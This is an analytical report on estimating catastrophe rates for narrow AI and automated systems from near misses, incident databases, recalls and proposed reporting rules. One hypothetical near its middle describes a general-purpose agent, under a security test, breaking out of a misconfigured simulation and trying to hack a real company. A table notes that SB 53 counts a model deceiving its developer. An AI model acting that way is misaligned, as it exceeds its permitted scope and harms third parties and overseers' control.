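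The order covers only physical impacts. When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, it declined to require reports of near misses, or of cases where the automation successfully intervened, because that would increase the burden on companies. NHTSA describes the order as a way to get early warning of defects, much as aviation uses incident reports. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which may give the public a chance to argue for a wider scope.

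### From near-collisions to a crash rate

Traffic researchers can get near-miss data without waiting for reports, because cameras and vehicle sensors record every close approach. Their method has four steps:

1. They track the road users and calculate the time to collision, which is the time until two of them would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. A car 20 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second has a time to collision of two seconds.
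2. They keep only the extremes, for example the smallest value in each encounter that fell below 1.5 seconds.
3. They fit a tail to those values, as statisticians do for financial losses.
4. They extend the tail to a time of zero, which is a collision. Multiplying the probability of reaching zero by the number of close encounters gives an estimated crash rate.

Suppose a junction has 2,000 encounters a year below 1.5 seconds, and the fitted scale σ is 0.3 seconds. When the tail index ξ is negative, as it often is for this kind of data, the curve ends at a finite value. If it ends before reaching zero, the model predicts that no crash will ever happen.

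| Tail index ξ | Chance that a close encounter is a crash | Crashes per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 150 | 13 |
| −0.1 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 |
| −0.15 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 |
| −0.2 | 0 | 0 |

If the true ξ is −0.1, a year of observations would narrow the estimate to between about 0.8 and 5 crashes a year, while three weeks would leave a range whose upper end is more than a thousand times its lower end.

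*The Extreme Value Theory Approach to Safety Estimation* (2006), by Songchitruksa and Tarko, was an early test of a similar method against real crashes. It measured how narrowly crossing vehicles missed each other at junctions with traffic lights, and compared the resulting estimates of right-angle collisions with police crash records. At seven of 12 junctions, the estimate fell within the range that the records supported. That is encouraging for a method that uses no crash data, but five failures out of 12 is a lot, and the short observation periods made the estimates very uncertain.

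Newer work uses the sensors on automated vehicles, which record the movements of everyone around them. According to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026), Anis and colleagues used such data to estimate short-term crash risk on six networks of main roads in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. Their version of time to collision works in two dimensions, so it covers vehicles that approach each other at an angle. *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025) extends the approach to whole road corridors and adds near misses with kerbs, lane edges and barriers, which most earlier models left out. These estimates could help a city find its dangerous roads, but they are less useful for judging the driving software because they combine the behaviour of automated cars with that of nearby human drivers.

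The extrapolation also assumes that a crash is just a slightly worse near miss. This is plausible when a driver brakes a little too late, but less so when a driver falls asleep and never brakes, because a fleet of alert drivers could have the same near misses without ever having that kind of crash.

### One fault in every car

Waymo's 2026 recalls involved a danger that time to collision can miss entirely. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo describes cars that drove into closed freeway lanes. In Phoenix, one car did so on 11 April and five more did on 19 April, driving past signs that the ramp was closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much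 priority to avoiding other hazards.

A car alone in a closed lane may not come close to anything, so its time to collision could look safe. These events were still precursors, because the next closed lane might have a road crew in it.

The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. The 13 events happened on only three days, so they are not independent. Human drivers also make mistakes at roadworks, but they do not all have the same fault at once.

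Miles are a poor measure of exposure for this kind of fault. A software release reaches the whole fleet quickly (the June fix took two weeks), so the relevant count is the number of releases. If a company had issued 50 major releases without a disaster, the $3/n$ rule would put an upper bound of 6% on the chance that the next one causes a disaster, however many millions of miles the cars had driven. In the first half of 2026, Waymo's fleet drove about 560,000 miles a day. At its past crash rate, the fleet would have a serious crash about every five months. A release that caused one every 10,000 miles would cause 56 in a day, unless Waymo noticed and stopped the cars.

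Precursors can prompt a company to act, and Waymo restricted freeway driving after both sets of events. But it resumed on 25 June with new software, and by November it had to recall its cars for entering closed freeway lanes again. The recall covered all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, as did another for cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways only days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). An analyst who had assumed in July that the fix worked, and removed the spring events from the record, would have underestimated the risk.

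### Harm after the first impact

Some of the worst harm in a crash can come after the impact, when the time to collision has already reached zero. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and knocked her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked hard, hit her and stopped. Its software mistook the impact for a side collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

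Pulling over is sensible after an ordinary bump, because a stopped car can cause another crash. The manoeuvre worked as designed but was based on an incorrect assessment of what had happened, which is the kind of accident that Leveson's method is designed to find. A near-collision model would at best have predicted the first impact, and would not have included the chance that the car then moved with someone underneath.

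California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later. In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so they would stay stopped after a similar collision. Cruise estimated that without the change, a crash like this with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The tenfold range reflects how uncertain the frequency of such crashes remained, even after one had injured someone.

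Minor collisions could provide some of the missing evidence. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than one mile per hour. These crashes test whether a car recognises what it has hit and responds correctly, though they reveal little about the force of a serious impact. An analyst could score each one by how well the car did this, much as the NRC scores a reactor event by how much protection remained.

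### Price crashes that last less than a second

Automated traders fail far more often and much faster than driverless cars do. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time*, Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2013) studied price movements too quick for people to react to. In their preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), they searched American stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for sudden crashes and spikes. To count as a crash, a price had to fall at least ten times without rising, by more than 0.8% in total, within 1.5 seconds. A spike was an equivalent rise.

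They found 18,520 of these events, or more than ten per trading day across the market. In one, a share price collapsed within 25 milliseconds and then quickly recovered. For comparison, a chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that the king is in checkmate.

The sizes of events that lasted longer than a second fitted a power law well, as those of larger market movements usually do. The fit broke down when Johnson and colleagues included crashes shorter than about 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than about 950. They concluded that humans and machines together set prices on the slower timescale, while machines alone set them on the faster one.

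Their explanation is that fast programs crowd into the same strategies. In their model, each trader uses whether the last $m$ price movements were up or down, and there are $2^{m+1}$ possible strategies. A very fast program has time to process only a little information. If 1,000 programs each use the last three movements, they share 16 strategies, so about 60 programs use each one and tend to buy or sell together. With the last 12 movements, there are 8,192 strategies and little crowding. Doubling the number of traders doubles the typical price swing when strategies are crowded, but raises it by only about 40% when they are not.

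### Were they precursors of a market-wide failure?

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the events might have been early signs of the 2008 crisis. The ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions, which were at the centre of the crisis, and the number of events seemed to vary with the long-term instability of the market. The researchers compare the events to tiny cracks in an aircraft's fuselage, which can appear before a piece breaks off.

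The evidence for the comparison is thin. Bank shares were extremely volatile and heavily traded during the crisis. A volatile share is more likely to move by 0.8%, and a heavily traded one has more chances to move ten times in a row, so the crisis could have caused the extra events. A fair test would compare bank shares with other shares that were equally volatile and heavily traded, and check whether the events increased before the trouble began. Spikes were also about as common as crashes, which would be odd if the events were a sign of approaching collapse. There is also no explanation of how a 25-millisecond price drop would lead to a bank's failure, whereas engineers understand well how a crack can break a fuselage.

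Later research supports a more ordinary explanation for many of the events. In *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012), Golub, Keane and Poon examined such crashes in the four most volatile months of the same period and attributed them mainly to market rules and to a type of order that trades on one exchange without first checking for better prices on others. If they are right, changing those rules could remove most of the small crashes without making a banking crisis any less likely.

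The sub-second events could be better precursors of a fast market-wide crash like that of 6 May 2010, when prices across the American market collapsed within minutes. But there was only one such crash in the period, against 18,520 small events, so the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1 in 3,300 to 1 in 700,000. The 2010 crash also lasted for minutes, and Johnson and colleagues found a different distribution of sizes at that slower timescale. Extending a curve from the sub-second events to such a crash would combine two populations that they separated.

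A more useful measure is how many shares jump together, because a market-wide crash has to spread. *Collective synchronization and high frequency systemic instabilities in financial markets* (Calcagnile, Bormetti and colleagues, 2018) found that large price movements in a set of American stocks had become much more synchronised since 2001. The more stocks moved together, the more likely another joint movement was soon afterwards. This helps predict joint movements in the near future, but not the chance of a crash larger than any on record. One jump involving 50 companies probably deserves more of a regulator's attention than 50 separate jumps that each reverse within a second.

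## What AI incident records show and leave out

Waymo publishes its mileage and stock exchanges record every price, so analysts can compare the number of small failures with the amount of use. Most automated systems have no such record. The main evidence about them comes from public databases that collect reports of harm from every kind of AI, from robotaxis to fake celebrity endorsements. These databases show many ways AI can fail, but analysts can't calculate a catastrophe rate from them. Only about a fifth of the recent cases in the best-documented database seem to involve narrow systems.

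### How the databases collect cases

Editors and members of the public submit reports, most of them news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Editors then write one record for each event. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played an important part. The editors do not judge whether each allegation is true. They file dangers that have not yet led to an event, such as a newly discovered weakness in a model, as "issues".

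The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that collects cases automatically. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* separates incidents from "hazards", which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. A near miss would normally count as a hazard.

People review each case in the AIAAIC repository, which covers controversies over AI, algorithms and automation. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) quotes the repository's definition of an incident as a sudden event that becomes public and takes the form of "a disruption, loss, emergency, or crisis". This definition would exclude a near miss that alarmed nobody.

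The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to read the AIID's reports and classify each incident by type and severity. Because it adds no cases of its own, a trend that appears in both the AIID and the tracker is one piece of evidence, not two.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus in the field on what an AI incident is, and counted near misses as incidents.

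### Near misses that the rules exclude

The AI Incident Database (AIID)'s *Defining an “AI Incident”* models its definition on aviation, where a cockpit fire that the crew quickly puts out counts as an incident. But under the AIID's current rules, a near miss counts only if something outside the system prevented the harm. An event qualifies if a worker cuts the power to a robot that is moving dangerously, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down.

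This rule excludes many of the events that nuclear analysts find most useful. Suppose a factory's robots move dangerously 200 times a year. An automatic stop catches 198 of the movements, a worker stops one by cutting the power, and one injures somebody. At most two of the 200 events would qualify for the AIID. An analyst who relied on it would put the rate of dangerous movements at least 100 times too low and would not learn that the automatic stop works 99% of the time. The rate formula requires both numbers.

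Even near misses that qualify are hard to identify from press reports. In an older set of 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, 15 were coded as near misses and 41 as harm, and the other 44 could not be classified as either. Li and colleagues studied 499 incidents involving generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and assumed the worst whenever a report did not give the outcome. In one case, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down, and the researchers assumed that the decision was wrong. Assuming the worst is reasonable for a catalogue of possible harms, but it can cause a near miss to be recorded as an accident.

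### Growth in the number of records

The AI Incident Database had just over 750 incidents in 2024, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). By the end of July 2026, its numbering had reached 1,618. Each incident can have several reports, and the database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, according to its *Our First 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (2026).

Much of this growth depends on what the editors choose to look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 109 new records from February to April 2026, and the next *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 from May to July, an increase of 36%. But many of the new records describe older events, including a wrongful arrest in 2021. Atherton had noticed fake political videos in Kosovo and searched the local press for earlier cases. At least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo, and these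 account for more than a third of the increase. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

The database also tends to count repeated failures once. Waymo's cars drove into closed freeway lanes in Arizona and California 13 times in the spring of 2026, but the AIID has a single record for these events. Another record covers more than 8,000 users whom Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Editors can add a later failure of the same kind as a "variant" of an existing incident. This grouping makes a type of failure easier to look up, but it makes the number of records almost useless for estimating how often that failure happens.

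### A check against mandatory reports

California requires companies that test driverless cars to report their collisions and mileage, so a news-based record can be checked against those reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares the state's collision reports with the AIID's 75 driverless-vehicle incidents from July 2014 to February 2025.

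The monthly counts in the two records were only weakly correlated, at 0.123, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. The AIID had at most four incidents in any month, while California had up to 22 collisions. Shifting one series by up to six months, to allow for slow reporting, did not produce a statistically significant correlation either.

Abraham and colleagues also used each record to sort the months into six phases, borrowed from the way health agencies describe epidemics, such as "rare occurrence" and "rapid expansion". The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would give 9.7%. (The study counts 85 months between January 2019 and February 2025, but there are only 74, so these figures may be slightly off.)

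When Cruise suspended its driverless cars in October 2023, its recorded collisions fell almost to zero, but the incident count in the AI Incident Database (AIID) rose because the press was writing about Cruise. An analyst using only the AIID could have concluded that the roads were becoming more dangerous.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AIID. More than half of the months in its series had no driverless-vehicle incidents, and even a random sample of collisions that small would track the total poorly. Some of its cases also came from outside California or involved cars with a human supervisor. These problems are also good reasons not to estimate a rate from the series.

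Dividing the number of incidents by mileage helps only a little. The AIID recorded 39 incidents from December 2020 to November 2024. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in California over the same period, which gives 1.67 incidents per million miles. Some of the incidents happened in other states and some were not crashes, so this is not a crash rate. The rate fell over the period, and Abraham and colleagues suggest that the number of incidents is explained by more driving rather than greater danger. That is plausible, but a decline this large could easily be chance (p = 0.27).

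Most kinds of AI have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video, the study estimated exposure from the number of people who had bookmarked eight popular programs for making them on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Bookmarks don't measure how much the programs are used, because one person may bookmark a program and never use it, while another may make a thousand fakes with it.

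Abraham and colleagues conclude that their statistical model cannot determine the phase from the AIID alone, but that human experts can do better. They used the AIID's reports to identify Waymo's arrival in California and Cruise's expansion and withdrawal. However, they already knew the industry's history, and all three events changed the amount of driverless driving without showing how dangerous each mile was.

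### A forecast of future records

The same study forecasts about 0.8 driverless-vehicle incidents a month from March 2025 to February 2026, or roughly ten over the year. In its model, the monthly count returns to its long-term average after an unusually bad month. The model does not include mileage, although driverless fleets were growing quickly. Its 95% interval runs from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month, which includes impossible negative counts.

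The forecast is also hard to check because the AIID is still adding incidents from the forecast year. Between May and July 2026 it added at least four involving robotaxis, including one in which a Zoox car crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic. The model predicts how many events will end up in the database, not how severe they will be, so even an accurate forecast would not give the probability of a catastrophe.

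### Severity scores

Abraham and colleagues also weighted the 75 incidents by severity. A negligible incident counted as 1 point, a minor one as 3, a substantial one as 10 and a severe one as 50. There were 33 negligible, 39 minor, three substantial and no severe incidents, for a total of 180 points.

The ratings came from a field meant to record impact on national security, which is a poor measure of physical harm. The fatal Tesla crash of 2016 and the fatal Uber crash of 2018 were rated neither severe nor substantial. The three incidents rated substantial were the Cruise dragging, a problem with the Waze navigation app during a wildfire, and allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance software. Rating the two fatal crashes as severe would add about 95 points, more than half the original total. The study's tentative finding that severity was rising (p = 0.08) therefore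 deserves little weight.

The MIT tracker uses a more suitable scale. It rates ten types of harm, including physical, financial and environmental harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents and did not apply the scale consistently. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models met the low standard of matching the experts' final joint ratings at least as well as the experts had matched each other.

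Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's ratings for 1,498 incidents. The tracker rates direct, indirect and inferred harm separately for each of the ten types, so each incident has 30 ratings. They treated the ratings as ordinal, so a 4 is worse than a 2 but not necessarily twice as bad. For each type of harm, they calculated how unevenly the incidents were spread over the five levels. The spread was most uneven for environmental harm, followed by harm to infrastructure, property and people's physical safety. They suggest that these types may deserve closer attention when governments or companies set priorities.

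The ranking is easy to misread because the index is highest when every incident has the same rating, even if that rating is "negligible". The main index has a maximum of 0.462, and environmental harm scores 0.461. On another measure in the same paper, which rises with the share of high ratings, environmental harm ranks last of the ten for direct harm. So environmental harm tops the ranking because almost every incident did a negligible amount of it. Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not by itself mean greater severity.

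Ordinal ratings also cannot replace the loss sizes that analysts need to fit a tail. Suppose the number of incidents at or above a given level falls tenfold with each step up the scale. The tail index ξ is then 1 if each step means ten times as much harm, but 0.5 if it means only about three times as much. That difference would change the estimated rate of the invented operator's \$10 billion loss more than a thousandfold.

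The top of the scale is especially vague. One of the tracker's records from 2018, apparently about the 737 MAX, concerns airline passengers and crew and is rated 4 for direct physical harm. If crashes that killed 346 people rate a 4, the one remaining level has to cover everything from a somewhat worse accident to the deaths of millions.

### Fewer incidents per use, but larger losses

Insurers need to know whether AI is becoming safer or is just being used more. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) studied this question for frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose models, in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. They built an index of incidents from AIID records, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of usage from the number of users and messages, the amount of text processed, and business spending.

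From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by about 100% a year and the usage index by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The fall was still at least 69% when any single source was removed.

However, removing sources one at a time does not reveal a bias they share. If people had become 80% less likely to report an incident, that alone would explain the recorded decline, with no change in the true rate. Trout and colleagues suspect that underreporting to the AIID is growing as AI failures become less newsworthy. Their index also combines actual harm with attempts that companies blocked, and does not count near misses separately. The closest like-for-like comparison uses only OpenAI's figures for 2024 and 2025. OpenAI's content-moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio fell by only about 12%,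 although better detection may have hidden a larger improvement.

Trout and colleagues also argue that the largest losses are growing. In 2022 the typical case was an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company was suing Google, claiming that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have since filed a growing number of wrongful-death suits against AI companies.

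These are only a few examples, and an allegation in a lawsuit is not a measured loss. We would also expect the largest loss to grow as the number of incidents grows. The incident index nearly quadrupled in two years. If the distribution of loss sizes stayed the same, with ξ equal to 1, the largest loss would typically nearly quadruple too, even though each incident would be no more dangerous than before.

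Neither trend gives a catastrophe rate. If the index is accurate and one incident in a million becomes a catastrophe, the yearly risk to society almost quadrupled while the risk per use fell by 80%. But nobody knows whether the fraction is one in a million or one in a thousand, or whether it stayed the same. Three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments, so one defect could cause losses at many customers at once.

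### Near misses that developers report

Developers can report failures that journalists would never see. The incident index that Trout and colleagues built includes the number of accounts Anthropic banned and the number of moderation actions OpenAI took on its own initiative. Some of these bans and actions stopped attempted misuse before it did harm, so they resemble near misses. The AIID would usually have no record of them, because the safeguard worked and the press did not cover them.

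These totals are hard to interpret. Over 80% of the actions that OpenAI took on its own initiative in 2024 came from a single decision to remove a feature called "discoverable links", and Trout and colleagues excluded them as an anomaly. They also point out that companies find more violations when they invest more in detection, so a careless company could report fewer near misses than a careful one.

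A detailed account of a single event could be more useful than a total number of incidents. Suppose a developer tests a general-purpose agent's hacking skills in what is meant to be a simulation. A configuration error has left the agent connected to the internet, and it tries to break into a real company's system. The developer can check each step the agent took, which a journalist usually cannot. But to turn such accounts into a rate, an analyst would need to know how many tests could have gone wrong in the same way. And if one configuration error affected several tests, their failures would not be independent.

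None of these cases is evidence about narrow systems, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures concern general-purpose models and the agent in the invented test is also general-purpose. A security test may be a narrow task, but the model performing it is still general-purpose. The absence of these cases from the narrow record is not evidence that narrow systems are safer, since the makers of narrow systems may have unpublished near misses.

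### What the records establish about narrow systems

None of the four collections defines incidents by whether the system was narrow. The themes in Atherton's list of 148 new records allow a rough division:

| Theme of the records | Records | Share | Type of system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems; automated decisions by institutions; pricing, hiring and profiling | 31 | 21% | Mostly narrow |
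| Chatbots; AI agents and cybersecurity; false citations and other errors in formal documents | 41 | 28% | Mostly general-purpose |
| Fake media and impersonation in scams, politics, sexual abuse and other settings | 76 | 51% | Cannot be classified |

About half of the records therefore cannot be classified by theme. A fake video could come from a face-swapping program or a general-purpose assistant, and its victims seldom know which. The problem extends beyond this batch, since the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* attributes about half of all reported incidents to systems that generate video, voice or images. The other two rows also contain exceptions. For example, the group on formal documents includes a very narrow system that misread graduates' names at a ceremony.

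Trout and colleagues started with 411 AI lawsuits and used keywords to keep the 217 that involved generative AI or AI agents. The 194 they removed, or 47%, included cases about driverless cars, facial recognition and credit scoring. Narrow systems may therefore make up a larger share of court cases than of recent AIID records. Neither share measures how dangerous narrow systems are, because reporters and lawyers choose cases for different reasons.

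The records show that narrow systems fail in varied and sometimes serious ways. In the AIID's 2026 records, a robotaxi drove onto a flooded road in San Antonio and was swept into a waterway, and a delivery robot crashed into a bus shelter because it failed to detect the glass. An uncrewed Navy vessel reportedly capsized a support boat after someone accidentally sent it a command. Google's earthquake alert system reportedly underestimated the 2023 earthquake in Turkey and did not send urgent warnings to millions of people. An engineer designing a similar system could add each of these failures to a list of hazards or include it as a branch in an event tree.

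AI incident records do not establish how often such failures happen, whether narrow systems are getting safer, or whether they are safer than general-purpose ones. A regulator also cannot infer from the small number of recorded disasters that the risk is low. Even the $3/n$ rule, which needs no data on near misses, requires the number of trials, and nobody has published that number for most narrow systems.

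## What a precursor programme for narrow AI would need

To calculate a catastrophe rate for a narrow system, an analyst needs to know how much people use it and how often its safeguards catch a failure. News-based databases contain neither, so a regulator would have to get both from the companies that build and run these systems. A hypothetical power-grid controller shows what a programme like the NRC's would have to collect.

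### Defining the catastrophe

The regulator first has to define the catastrophe for each domain, as the NRC did when it chose core damage. For a power grid, it might be a blackout that leaves a million people without electricity for a day. For driverless cars, it might be a software fault that kills ten people before the company stops the fleet. A grid controller that overcharges every customer for a month has failed badly but come no closer to causing a blackout, so the failure belongs in a different record.

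Suppose the controller decides how much power each station produces and which lines carry it. About 20 times a year, it issues a command that could overload a line and start a large blackout. A software check compares each command with the limits of the lines, but misses 5% of the dangerous ones. A human operator reviews the commands that pass and misses 10% of the dangerous ones. Protective equipment then disconnects an overloaded line automatically, but fails 1% of the time. The rate is

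20 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 catastrophes a year,

or one in 1,000 years. The analyst can also score each event by the protection that remained, as for a reactor:

| What stopped the command | Events per year | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Software check | 19 | 0.00005 |
| Operator | 0.9 | 0.001 |
| Protective equipment | 0.099 | 0.01 |
| Nothing (blackout) | 0.001 | 1 |

A command that got past both the check and the operator scores 0.01, because only the protective equipment was left. That is 200 times the score of a command the check caught, although neither command caused a blackout.

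### Getting companies to report

The programme would need a law requiring companies to report near misses. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim compare incident reporting in nine American industries, and their railway example shows the weakness of voluntary reporting. The railway regulator copied aviation's confidential reporting system, which NASA runs, and had NASA run the railway version too. Only 23 of 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim expect similar trouble in AI, where companies compete fiercely and have almost no labour unions, which help run some of the airlines' programmes.

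A voluntary channel would still be useful for staff who see something their employer has not reported. An estimated 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft reach the FAA. Most of these reports come through one central system, but at least ten others contribute, according to the full version of Wei and Heim's study.

The law also has to define precisely what companies must report. Wei and Heim describe how car makers exploited vague rules about safety defects by giving regulators confusing answers and denying that problems were related to safety. One company later recalled its cars for a problem it had said was unrelated to safety. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, so companies did not report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about breaches fell by 13.1%.

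For the grid, the rule could cover any command that would have taken a line above its limit, whichever barrier stopped it. Fifty controllers would then produce about 1,000 reports a year. Software could file the 950 or so reports on commands that the check caught, leaving about 50 for people to investigate.

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems succeed both in helping an industry learn and in punishing it, because people who expect a fine tend not to report. A company should therefore face no penalty for a near miss it reports, but a large one for hiding one.

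### Exposure and logs

The regulator also needs exposure data, so that a controller does not look less safe just because a company uses it in more regions. Hours of operation would be enough, but the total number of commands would be better if the controller is much busier on some days. Ideally, companies would report both, and separate out the hours when the grid was under strain.

Companies must also keep logs that show why each barrier failed. For the grid, these would include the forecast the controller used, the command, the result of the check, what the operator saw on screen, and how long the operator took to decide. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) also calls for organisational records, such as design changes and who approved them. Wei and Heim warn that companies sometimes keep fewer records when they fear a court will see them,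 so the law should specify a minimum.

Automatic logs will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in cloud services for generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automatic monitors found the rest.

### Measuring the barriers

With these records, the analyst can build an event tree for the controller. The tree's accuracy depends on its failure probabilities, and near misses provide data on some of these much faster than on others. On one grid, the software check would be tested 20 times a year, but the protective equipment only once in ten years.

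Tests can provide the missing data. Engineers could run 1,000 known dangerous commands through the software check. If it missed 50, the 95% interval for its failure rate would be 3.7% to 6.5%. Testing the operator requires drills, which are slower and more expensive. If operators missed 10 of 100 commands, the interval would be 5% to 18%. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 tests of the protective equipment without a failure would only just show that it fails less than 1% of the time, so grid companies would have to pool their results.

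Making these tests realistic is difficult if the same fault that produces the command also misleads the operator.

### When barriers fail for the same reason

Suppose the controller and the operator use the same demand forecast. It wrongly predicts a mild evening, so the controller plans to send too much power down one line. The operator checks the plan against the same forecast, sees nothing wrong, and now misses 80% of dangerous commands instead of 10%. The rate becomes

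20 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 catastrophes a year,

or one in 125 years. This is a common-cause failure, and it makes a catastrophe eight times as likely although no barrier has become worse at handling other kinds of error.

In practice, only some dangerous commands would come from bad forecasts. If a quarter did, those five commands a year would contribute 0.002 to the rate and the other 15 would contribute 0.00075. The total would be 0.00275, and the five commands would account for almost three-quarters of it. In drills with a correct forecast on the screen, operators would miss 10% of the commands, so the analyst would still calculate 0.001.

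Near misses could reveal the problem quickly. Suppose bad forecasts cause all the dangerous commands, and three commands get past the software check in three years. An operator who misses 10% of such commands has a 2.8% chance of missing at least two of the three, compared with 90% for an operator who misses 80%. Two misses out of three would therefore be strong evidence of a shared cause, even though nobody had lost power.

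The remedy depends on finding that cause. Giving the operator a second forecast from an independent supplier could lower the rate from 0.008 to about 0.001. Halving the failure rate of the protective equipment would lower it only to 0.004 and would probably cost more.

AI makes this kind of dependence easy to create by accident. A company might use one model to write commands and a second copy of the same model to check them. The copy would probably catch random slips, but it could repeat any mistake that came from the training data. If the check missed half of such commands instead of 5%, and the operator relied on the model's explanation and missed 80%, 20 commands a year would lead to 0.08 catastrophes a year, or one in about 12 years.

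Copies of one system can also fail together in different places. Neighbouring grids often help each other in an emergency, so the worst case is a blackout on both at once. Suppose each grid has a 0.001 chance of a blackout per year. If the causes are independent, both would black out on the same day about once in 365 million years. If a tenth of each grid's risk comes from faults in shared software that affect both on the same day, a double blackout would happen about once in 10,000 years. The risk to each grid is the same in both cases, so a regulator who examined the grids one at a time would not notice the difference.

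### Versions and the duty to act

The analyst has to keep a separate record for each software version. Suppose the first version issued 20 dangerous commands in a year, and the second issued 20 in its first three months. The combined record gives a rate of 32 a year, but the version now running the grid is issuing them at a rate of 80 a year, so the combined figure is too low by a factor of 2.5.

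Some of the earlier data still apply after an update. New controller software does not make the protective equipment less reliable, so the equipment's test results remain valid. The operator's record remains valid only if the update did not change the screen, alarms or workload. A model that treats each barrier separately is therefore more useful than a single accident count, which would have to restart after every major update.

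Someone independent of the company should do the scoring. The company should be able to comment on a score but not set it, as at the NRC.

The regulator must also decide in advance what action, beyond another review, a high score will trigger. For example, it could require a written explanation within 30 days for a score of 0.001. For a score of 0.01, it could require the company to switch to manual control until the analyst understood the fault, if operators could run the grid safely without the controller. With 50 controllers and independent barriers, about 45 events a year would reach only the lower threshold and five would reach the higher one.

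### What the law requires in December 2026

None of the three best-known laws on AI incidents would create such a programme:

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Covers narrow systems? | Do near misses count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Formally, but the main high-risk rules start in December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, if they are high-risk, with large exceptions | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No, only frontier models | Only when a model deceives its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk |
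| New York's RAISE Act | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No, only frontier models | Same definition as California |

The AI Act comes closest to what a programme for narrow systems needs, because it classifies systems by their use and not by how general they are. Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report a "serious incident" within 15 days, or within ten for a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows that the definition covers only events that led to harm. The provider would therefore not have to report the controller's command if protective equipment stopped it, even though the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025), a page announcing draft guidance on Article 73, says the duty aims to "detect risks early".

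The wording might not cover every blackout, because a disruption of critical infrastructure counts only if it is both serious and "irreversible", and engineers usually restore power within days. The provider would still have to report a blackout that led to a death, serious harm to someone's health, or serious damage to property.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their main requirements. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, which includes critical infrastructure according to *EU AI Omnibus*, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment did not postpone Article 73, so the duty to report has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 73 probably has little practical effect yet, because it is hard to see how a provider could have duties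 for a high-risk system before the rules that define one apply.

The delay happened partly because technical standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then.

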